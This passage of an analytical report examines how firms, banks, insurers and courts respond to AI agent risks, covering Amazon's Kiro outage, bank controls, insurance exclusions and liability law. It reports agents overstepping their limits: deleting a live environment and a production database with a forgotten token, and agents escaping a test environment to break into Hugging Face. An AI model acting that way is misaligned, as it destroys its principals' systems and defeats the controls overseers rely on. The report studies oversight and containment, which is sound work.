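An accident like this one happens only if the agent attempts something destructive and its access lets the attempt succeed. Suppose an agent attempts something destructive in one task out of 1,000 and has overly broad access in one task out of 20. If the two are unrelated, about one task in 20,000 ends in damage. Amazon's explanation is about the broad access and its critics' explanation is about the destructive attempt, so both can be right.

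Amazon is right that a correctly configured role would have prevented the outage, whatever Kiro attempted. But its claim that a person could have done the same thing is less convincing, because an engineer with that role would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment. According to The Decoder, which cites the newspaper's report, a senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages small but entirely foreseeable.

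Amazon also has a reason to prefer its own explanation, since it sells Kiro to other companies. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Quinn notes that AWS normally handles an outage with a terse status notice, yet Amazon published two posts correcting the Financial Times within three weeks when AI was involved. A company that sells agents can protect its reputation by disputing the cause of a failure as well as by preventing the next one.

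Amazon denied that AI was to blame in this case, but it also announced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The peer review requirement is the best documented of Amazon's new rules because Amazon announced it itself.

### Who must sign off a change to the shop

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's retail site failed for about six hours, and shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it was one of four high-severity incidents in a week. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March. The note mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each fault spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in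 the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

Roytburg, citing the newspaper, reports that the note no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes by the time of the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions. In its second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and that the newspaper had already corrected some of its initial claims.

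Other internal documents still pointed to tighter rules. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* says Amazon wanted this "controlled friction" while it built longer-term safeguards.

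The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. If the two-review rule covered every change to those systems, with or without AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for engineers who use AI. Treadwell's sentence about AI-assisted changes is harder to reconcile with the denial, unless Amazon dropped the idea before it took effect.

In the only incident that Amazon connects to AI, an AI tool drew a wrong conclusion from an outdated internal wiki, and an engineer followed its advice. Least privilege for agents does not prevent this kind of failure, because a person makes the change. A second reviewer might catch it.

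Reviewers cost money, and Amazon had just cut 16,000 corporate jobs. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes. The company had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. A developer interviewed for *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) said her work had become mostly fixing what AI breaks. More code and fewer senior engineers leave less time for each review, so reviewers are more likely to approve code without reading it.

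### What the banks restricted

Banks have to deal with their customers' AI agents as well as their own. A customer might give an assistant her login and ask it to pay her bills. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have all restricted or blocked such third-party agents because they have trouble telling what a customer has authorised from what a rogue agent is doing. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure login, told Daly that the banks are right to do this until agents carry verifiable credentials. He envisages a signed authorisation that banks could check and audit, identifying the customer and listing what the agent may do. His organisation is developing standards of this kind, so he has a stake in their adoption.

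Reuters revealed the restrictions on banks' own agents in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several banks set up internal teams to examine their own systems. Reuters cites varying numbers of people as sources for the resulting measures.

| What banks are doing with their own agents | Sources |
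|---|---|
| Limiting access, for example to critical systems, and improving detection of harmful activity | four |
| Narrowing agents' credentials and authorised activities | two |
| Isolating test environments from daily operations | two |
| Managing agents through existing identity and access programmes | two |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | one |
| Keeping passwords and records out of agents' reach | one |
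| Planning how to keep operating if an agent has to be shut down | one |

All of these sources are unnamed, and the article does not attribute any measure to a particular bank, so readers cannot tell whether one bank has taken all seven measures or several have taken one or two each. Still, these are the measures one would expect a security team to choose after an agent escaped a test environment and used other people's systems.

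The limit on running time is the least obvious of them. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful in any hour, the chance is about 0.8% over an eight-hour shift and about 15% over a full week, whether the agent runs continuously or in 21 separate shifts. Splitting up the work therefore doesn't reduce the risk by itself, but it helps if somebody checks the agent's work between runs, or if agents become more likely to go astray the longer they pursue a task.

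One anonymous source told Reuters that the Hugging Face break-in had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest AI models. This single account is the most direct evidence that an agent's public failure led other companies to hold back. It concerns only the latest models, so a bank could have been slower to adopt those while running more agents than before on older ones.

### A change of address

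The following example of access rules is invented, but it follows practices that security specialists recommend. A bank wants an agent to update customers' postal addresses. This permission is riskier than it sounds, because a thief who can change an address can have a new bank card sent to it.

The head of customer service asks for the permission because her department will benefit from it. She has to describe the task narrowly. The agent will change the address field only when the customer has an open request, and it won't touch phone numbers, passwords or balances. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, argues in Zorz (2026), *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, that the business leader who approves a use should also own its outcome. Otherwise the security department ends up answering for decisions it did not make.

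The bank's access team and the manager responsible for the customer database then grant the permission. They give the agent its own identity, with a credential that can edit one field. The bank would differ here from Amazon, where Kiro worked with an engineer's permissions in December. An agent that uses an employee's account can do everything that employee can, and the records show the employee's name beside the agent's actions.

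For each change, the database logs the agent's identity, the model version, the customer's request, the old and new addresses, and the time. Keeping the old address lets the bank reverse a mistake. A log of single changes can still miss a harmful sequence, such as an agent correctly changing an address and then ordering a card that nobody asked for. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security managers, told Daly that auditors of agents must test whole sequences of actions, including unexpected ones. He would have the bank reassess its controls when it updates the model, connects a new tool, changes the prompt or widens the agent's task, with more scrutiny for riskier changes.

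The security team can revoke the permission at any hour without asking customer service. Woollacott's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a survey in which 49% of organisations said they disable an agent's identity or revoke its tokens, 42% shut down the computing environment it runs in, and 33% change its access rules in real time. Shutting down the environment stops the agent but leaves its credential valid, so another program that finds the credential can still use it, as the agent at PocketOS did with a forgotten token. Revoking the credential blocks the agent's access to the database but leaves it running with whatever other access it has. A careful bank would do both and then give the waiting address changes to its staff, so it needs a plan for working without the agent.

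### What supervision adds

Government examiners inspect banks' controls and can demand changes before any customer has lost money, whereas an ordinary company can go without such controls for years and face no consequences unless something goes wrong. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that US supervisors were asking banks to show which guardrails limit their models' behaviour and what data the models can access. They were also asking about human oversight and kill switches, which stop a system immediately.

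Supervision therefore adds a term to the earlier rule. The bank drops an approval step only when

V > p(sL + R) + qF

where q is the yearly chance that an examiner objects to the missing step, and F is what it costs the bank to satisfy the examiner. The shop that bore a fifth of its loss dropped the step, with an expected cost of $20,000 against a gain of $60,000. If a bank has the same figures plus a 10% chance of an objection that would cost $1m to put right, its expected cost rises to $120,000 and the step stays. The extra $100,000 does not depend on p, so a bank that considers its agent perfectly safe still has a reason to keep the step.

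The supervisors have no specific rules for agents. They rely on existing frameworks for managing models, suppliers and consumer protection, according to The Daily Record, whose sources are also unnamed. But generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope" of the newest guidance on models, according to a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The bulletin, quoted in the newsletter *The Diligence Wall* (2026), also states that not complying with the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies had promised a separate request for information on AI but had not issued it by 9 May.

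This gap could make banks more relaxed or more cautious. With no written rule on agents to break, a bank is harder to fault, but it also has no list of controls to show an examiner who asks whether it has done enough. JPMorgan Chase has asked the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, for concrete descriptions of good practice. It also wants minimum standards for the companies that supply agents, which would shift some of the work from banks to their vendors. JPMorgan admits that many practices for governing agents are still new and applied unevenly across the industry.

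Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Kill switches were the choice of 34%, and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* overstates this result, because a bank can be least prepared in an area and still have something in place. Still, supervisors were asking about kill switches in the same half-year as the survey.

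### What surveys say about everyone else

Outside banking, companies seem to have been loosening their rules. In an October 2026 survey reported by Zorz, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. If everyone answered both questions, at least 21% had dropped some approvals without being able to audit everything their agents did.

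The 70% figure counts a company that no longer requires human approval for password resets the same as one that no longer requires it for payments, so it does not mean that 70% of organisations let agents act without limits. On a stricter question, roughly three in ten respondents were willing to let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

The survey probably comes from Illumio, since Nandakumara is the only person Zorz quotes. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, so it gains when customers worry about agents going where they shouldn't. When respondents named their two main controls for AI, an explicit definition of what an agent may do came last, chosen by a quarter, which fits Illumio's sales pitch especially well. Nandakumara's explanation is still plausible. He says nobody knows at first what a new agent needs, so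 companies plan to restrict it later, and "that day rarely comes".

Other surveys report similar results, but they have similar sponsors. Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% enforced least privilege. According to Cequence, the rest gave agents broad standing permissions, and some never reviewed them. AAP reports that in an Economist Enterprise survey of more than 800 business decision-makers, 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. Rubrik, which supported that study, sells data recovery and so has a commercial interest in its conclusion that disruption is inevitable.

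In a Darktrace survey, only 14% of respondents let AI act alone to fix problems, and 70% required a person's approval. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but Darktrace, another security vendor, asked only about security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them. These teams know better than most what an account with too much access can do, and a wrong response can cut off a working system. The two 70% figures are compatible if companies keep requiring approval for actions they consider dangerous and drop the requirement for others.

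There is also no good evidence that auditing has improved. *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (Help Net Security, July 2025) reported that 52% of companies could track and audit all the data their agents used or shared. The newer survey's 49% refers to every action, which is a harder standard, so the small drop may not mean that auditing got worse. Companies that cannot audit their agents can miss what the agents do, and so cannot report it. In *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, O'Flaherty (2026) reports that experts suspect agents may already be exceeding their instructions inside businesses without anyone knowing.

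### Fewer agents or tighter conditions

Security policy has clearly reduced the use of agents only in customers' bank accounts, where five large banks restrict or block outside agents. The reported caution about new models may be another example. Elsewhere, companies have mostly changed the conditions agents work under. Amazon added reviews while still pressing its developers to use AI, and the banks in Reuters' report narrowed their own agents' access, with no reports that they withdrew the agents.

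Tighter conditions can still reduce what agents do. Anthropic research cited by Roytburg in a March 2026 article found that AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematics but was automating only about 33%, partly because of legal constraints and institutional obstacles. Those obstacles presumably include security rules, though her account of the research doesn't separate them from the rest.

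The effect may also reverse over time. Deloitte shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about having a person review every step. It recommends that banks design controls that treat agents as active operators inside their systems. Evident's *How to unchain your agent* argues that banks must keep agents on limited, low-risk tasks until they have such controls, and can then start to take people out of the loop. Both firms advise banks on AI and would like them to adopt more of it. But if they are right, a bank that gives its agent a separate identity, a narrow credential and a complete log in 2026 is also preparing to drop the approval step later.

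## Insurers' exclusions for AI losses

Unlike banks, most companies have no examiners inspecting them, but nearly all buy insurance. An insurer that may have to pay for an AI agent's mistakes has good reason to ask what the agent can do.

### Price, conditions and refusal

An insurer can restrain a company by charging more, attaching conditions to its cover, or refusing to cover a risk. The invented shop in the first section gained $60,000 a year by dropping its approval step, at an expected cost of $20,000, because others bore four-fifths of the loss. An insurer that bore that share could add $50,000 to the premium of any shop without the step, which would raise the expected cost of dropping it to $70,000. It could instead keep the premium the same and pay only if a person had approved the agent's change. A shop that dropped the step would then bear the whole expected loss of $100,000.

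An exclusion is a clause by which an insurer refuses to cover a type of loss. A shop that drops the review step loses as much under an exclusion as it would under a condition requiring review. But an exclusion also leaves a shop that keeps the step uninsured against whatever its reviewer misses, so the shop gains less from review than it would under a condition.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, and that insurers regulate mainly by withdrawing cover. One precedent it cites is the 2012 sanctions, which kept Iranian oil off the market by denying tankers the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require. The comparison is limited because an uninsured tanker could not dock,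 whereas a shop that loses its AI cover can usually keep operating. The shop may still lose business, since many large customers refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers.

### Silent cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. If an AI system caused a type of loss the policy covered, the insurer paid because nothing in the wording excluded it. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The term comes from "silent cyber", the cover for hacking losses that insurers found in their ordinary policies about twenty years ago and then largely removed.

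The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover. According to CSIS, researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-authored the estimate. AIUC gains if customers decide they need a separate policy.

Silent cover probably weakens companies' incentive to take care, as Shavell's analysis would predict, because many insurers have not asked about precautions. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market found that insurers collected little data on how their customers used AI. Ending silent cover could therefore make companies more cautious, even if insurers offer no replacement cover.

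Insurers mostly worry about many claims arriving together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1m loss from its AI agents. On average, the insurer pays $10m a year. If the losses are independent, it pays more than $20m in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies run the same model and any fault hits them all at once, it pays $1bn in about one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

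### The three Verisk forms

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most US general liability policies are based on. In January 2026, it made available three optional exclusions for generative AI. Each is an endorsement, an amendment that an insurer attaches to a policy.

A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays when the insured company injures someone or damages their property. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", such as libel or copyright infringement in an advertisement. Products and completed operations cover, which companies can buy as a separate policy, pays for harm from goods they have sold or work they have finished.

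| Form | Policy it amends | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three use the same definition of generative AI, which is reproduced in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big “I”, a trade association of US insurance agents. It covers a machine-learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video or code. A coding agent almost certainly qualifies, since the model behind it writes text and code. But Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting separate exclusions for agentic AI,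 which suggests that the existing wording may be open to dispute.

The phrase "arising out of" could also extend an exclusion to jobs where AI did only a small part of the work. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply to that claim. As of July, no leading case had established how courts would read the new exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

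The best figures on the adoption of these exclusions count insurers' filings with state regulators, not policies. By 31 July 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force. Only Minnesota had none. Regulators have rejected few filings, and when they did, it was usually because the wording was too broad or lacked a proper definition.

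An insurer that files a form may never use it. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls such a form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. AIG, for example, secured the option but said it had no plans to use it. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice-president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that the broker Gallagher has seen the exclusions start to appear in general liability policies. There is no public count of the policies that contain them.

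### Berkley's broader wording

W. R. Berkley, a US commercial insurer, wrote its own "absolute" exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by any person or entity. It therefore applies to all AI, including older systems that only sort or predict, and to a supplier's agent as well as the insured company's own. CSIS points out that because the exclusion includes alleged use, a plaintiff need only assert that AI was involved, however weakly, for the insurer to invoke it.

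Berkley designed the exclusion for insurance policies that mostly cover financial loss, such as directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, and errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays when a company's professional mistakes cost its clients money. The exclusion also applies to claims about a company's own policies and procedures on AI. That alone would probably exclude a lawsuit accusing directors of supervising their AI agents badly.

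Other insurers may not adopt exclusions as broad as Berkley's. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive when nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge for covering the risk.

### A deleted database, policy by policy

Suppose a company that makes booking software for car rental firms suffers a deletion like the one at PocketOS. It spends $150,000 to restore data and loses $250,000 of its own income. Rental firms claim another $600,000 from it because their customers arrived to find no booking. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the company's policies have no deductible.

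The company first turns to its general liability policy. The policy pays nothing, with or without the CG 40 47 exclusion, because nobody was hurt, no physical object was damaged, and electronic data usually does not count as property under this kind of policy. ISO removed digital losses from its standard forms over the 2000s and 2010s. CG 40 47 might matter if the database had belonged to a hospital and a nurse had then given a patient the wrong drug, because the patient could claim for bodily injury.

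Cyber insurance seems more likely to pay. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) lists system recovery and business interruption among the losses that cyber insurance covers, so a policy could cover the company's own $400,000 loss. But most cyber policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorised access or an attack on a server. If an agent deletes a database using access it was meant to have, that may not qualify. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of a credential.

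PocketOS could have argued that the access was unauthorised, since nobody had meant the agent to use the token. An insurer could answer that the token was valid and that the company had left it where the agent could read it. Coverage may also depend on how the policy defines "user". If the term means an employee or contractor, a rogue agent's actions may not be covered at all, according to a post-mortem of the Hugging Face break-in cited by CSIS. Some cyber policies also cover system failures that involve no attacker, and such a clause could help PocketOS more with this loss than the absence of an AI exclusion.

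Cyber insurers have so far mostly clarified how their wording applies to AI instead of excluding AI losses. QBE, for instance, says it will keep paying for conventional cyber incidents caused by AI. But some executives told Reuters that insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, and that if an agent worked as designed but made a costly decision, some insurers might classify that as a non-cyber event.

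The rental firms' $600,000 fits best under the company's technology errors-and-omissions insurance. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, reports that some insurers now decline to cover liability for AI outputs or have added exclusions for AI errors. Berkley's wording would exclude the whole $600,000. A sublimit caps what the policy pays for one type of loss, so a $100,000 sublimit for AI losses would leave the company to pay the other $500,000.

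| Policy | Pays at best | Pays at worst | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | $0 | $0 | Electronic data is not property |
| Cyber | $400,000 | $0 | The definitions of "security event" and "user", and any cover for system failure |
| Technology errors and omissions | $600,000 | $0 | Any AI exclusion or sublimit |

The company could recover all of the $1m or none of it, and CG 40 47 does not affect which. If the yearly risk of such a deletion is 2%, the company's expected yearly cost ranges from nothing to $20,000, depending on clauses that get much less publicity than the Verisk forms.

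The company might also be left without coverage if its cyber insurer called the deletion a software failure and its errors-and-omissions insurer relied on an AI exclusion. Fenwick calls this "gap risk" and suggests that companies read their policies together, since the same event can fall under different policies depending on how the plaintiff words the claim.

### Policies written for AI

Some insurers are instead covering AI expressly, but their requirements for customers vary widely. Testudo, which launched its policy in January 2026, covers financial losses that a customer's generative AI causes to others, so it might pay the rental firms. It promises not to conduct invasive audits, which makes the cover easier to buy but gives Testudo less opportunity to find out that an agent can delete a live database. Testudo said before the launch that it would not yet insure AI developers or companies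 that modify their models.

Other insurers examine a customer's AI more closely. Beazley's underwriters require companies to answer structured questions about how they govern their AI before they can get cover. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI performance since 2018. It agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the system misses it. This works better for a program that screens mortgage applications than for an agent, which may make a serious mistake even if its overall record is excellent.

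AIUC writes up to $50m of cover per customer and promotes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, against which companies can seek certification. Certification could affect agents' permissions if it required an approval step for deletions or a separate credential for each agent. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would then control some of the agents' permissions itself, though it had raised only $10m by October 2026.

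The market for these policies is still small, with limits of about $25m to $50m per customer. Analysts at Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, expect some exclusions to stay absolute and others to restore cover for AI use that a company discloses and can audit. Companies that keep complete logs of their agents' actions would benefit from the second type, but about half of the organisations in the October survey could not keep such logs.

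### No known case of a changed permission

There is no public evidence that an insurer's condition has led a company to withdraw a permission from an AI agent or restore an approval step. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports early signs that insurers consider a company's AI practices before offering cover, but no standard approach to doing so. Replit, Railway and Amazon changed their rules after accidents, but none publicly credited an insurer.

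Companies rarely publish their negotiations with insurers, and many had not yet renewed their policies when the Verisk forms appeared, so some changes may have gone unreported. Many companies may also not know that their cover has changed, in which case the exclusions would not make their managers more cautious. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns brokers that most of their clients have not checked their cover.

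The history of cyber insurance gives little reason to expect strict conditions soon. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurance had largely failed as a form of regulation, because insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. CSIS accepts this finding but also states that cyber underwriters' requirements determined how companies handled security in practice. Both claims can be partly true if insurers got companies to install particular safeguards without checking how well the companies used them.

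Insurers may also not know which safeguards to require. Erin Kenneally, who founded a company that aims to sell underwriters better evidence, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. That figure depends heavily on what counts as an AI incident and a standard control. Ordinary security measures such as narrower credentials and separate backups would have helped PocketOS.

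### The developers' own cover

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits that could cost billions of dollars. OpenAI had bought up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, according to people familiar with the policy. Another person said the figure was much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses (Carrier Management, 2025). Anthropic was already using its own resources for part of a $1.5bn copyright settlement (The Decoder, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*).

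A year later, Anthropic confirmed the shortage of cover in the filing for its stock market listing. It warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) that the filing also confirms insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement. The $300m figure for OpenAI still comes from unnamed sources who disagreed with one another.

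Anthropic can now pay far larger claims itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at about $131bn, so the settlement equals roughly 1% of it. The company also has around $800bn of commitments to buy computing power, so a very large claim would compete with its growth plans well before it exhausted its cash.

Having so little insurance should in principle make a developer slightly more careful, because it pays for its own mistakes. Suppose a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of a $10bn liability. Its expected cost is $100m a year without insurance, and $97m, before the premium, with $300m of cover. That $3m difference would change a decision about research agents only if the decision were already very close. Being uninsured adds no caution about the part of any harm that exceeds the developer's assets.

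Limited insurance leaves a developer without an outside inspector who would lose money if its controls failed. An insurer with $10bn at stake could justify sending engineers to examine how research agents get their credentials, but one with $300m at stake has much less reason to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns to cover its own risks. A captive gives the developer a fund for claims, but unless the captive passes much of the risk to outside reinsurers, no independent company has a reason to inspect the developer's controls.

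Losing an inspector seems the more serious of the two effects, although developers never had an insurer in that role. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to give them one by making liability insurance compulsory, as it is for nuclear plants. CSIS objects that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, whereas companies have built AI into millions of business processes. This objection is good for AI that businesses deploy but weaker for developers' own research, which takes place at a handful of known companies.

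Insurers would need access to an AI system to inspect it. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, found in June 2026 that Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model left insurers unable to judge what the model could do. A government that made insurance compulsory could require AI companies to give insurers access. It would also have to decide what the insurance must cover, because an insurer that pays only customers' claims has little reason to examine research agents that no customer uses.

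## Who pays in law for an agent's mistakes

The booking-software company in the last example hoped an insurer would pay the rental firms' $600,000 claim. But liability insurance covers only what a company legally owes, and this one may owe much less than the rental firms lost. The law therefore strongly affects s, the share of a loss that a company bears in the rule for dropping an approval step.

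### Three kinds of claim

Someone who loses money through an agent's mistake can try to recover it by suing for breach of contract, for negligence or under product liability law. A contract claim requires proof that the other party broke a promise and that the breach caused a loss, but often not that the other party was careless. If a hosting company promises hourly backups and fails to make them, it has broken its promise whatever the reason. But normally only the parties to a contract can sue for breach of it, and its terms may limit what they can recover.

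Negligence law also protects strangers. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused a foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* summarises the state's existing law as making everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". An agent has no legal duties, so the claimant has to find a careless decision by a person or company, such as leaving a powerful token in a readable file.

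In a product liability claim, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage of a type the law covers, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. These rules developed around physical goods, and American courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

| Claim | Who can bring it | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle when an agent deletes business data |
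|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A promise, a breach and a resulting loss | Caps and exclusions in the terms |
| Negligence | Anyone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care | A lack of reasonable care that caused the loss | The loss is purely financial |
| Product liability in the EU | People, but not companies | A defect, covered damage and a causal link | The rules don't cover business data |

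### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI concerns a bereavement fare at Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page stating that the fare could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt paid full price for flights both ways and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused it.

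In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The case is famous for this argument, which is Rivers' interpretation of the airline's vaguer one. He called it remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

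Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that applies to false statements. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Rivers's own figures come to C$670.88 in damages, but two arithmetic errors reduced the award by C$20.

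The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case from written submissions. The airline gave Rivers no information about how the chatbot worked, so he did not have to decide how much testing a careful company would do before letting customers use one. He found Air Canada careless mainly because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

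Rivers also did not decide whether a company can disclaim its chatbot's errors in its terms. Air Canada tried to rely on its conditions of carriage but never produced the relevant text, so the defence failed for lack of evidence. An airline that submitted its terms might do better, at least against a business customer.

Lawyers have responded cautiously to the ruling. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told fellow legal scholars that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a note on Barry Sookman's technology law blog, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Still, a company that denies responsibility for its agent's actions now has to explain why the tribunal was wrong to find that position absurd.

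Small awards may put little pressure on a company even when the law is clear. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers in the same way and one in 50 had pursued a claim. The airline would have paid about C$13,000 in damages for C$650,000 of harm, or 2% (s = 0.02).

### The defence California abolished

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from using the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Labour unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed it.

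The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. A defendant can still:

- dispute that the AI caused the harm;
- argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm;
- blame another person or company in whole or in part;
- raise any other defence that the law already allows.

California senators amended *AB 316* in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The law creates no new right to compensation. A claimant who sues for negligence must still prove that the company was careless.

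Foreseeability looks like the most useful of the remaining defences, since it comes close to the argument that AB 316 bars. A company in PocketOS's position could not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to find and use a forgotten token. That argument has been weaker since April 2026, because millions of people have now read about an agent doing this. Bad publicity can therefore increase legal liability by making it harder for the next company to call a similar accident unforeseeable. California itself relies on foreseeability in its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI.

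AB 316 also makes it riskier for a company to deny that its AI was at fault. Amazon, for example, attributed the Kiro outage to misconfigured access controls. A customer suing over the outage for negligence could use that explanation as evidence that the company had been careless with permissions.

### Software becomes a product in Europe

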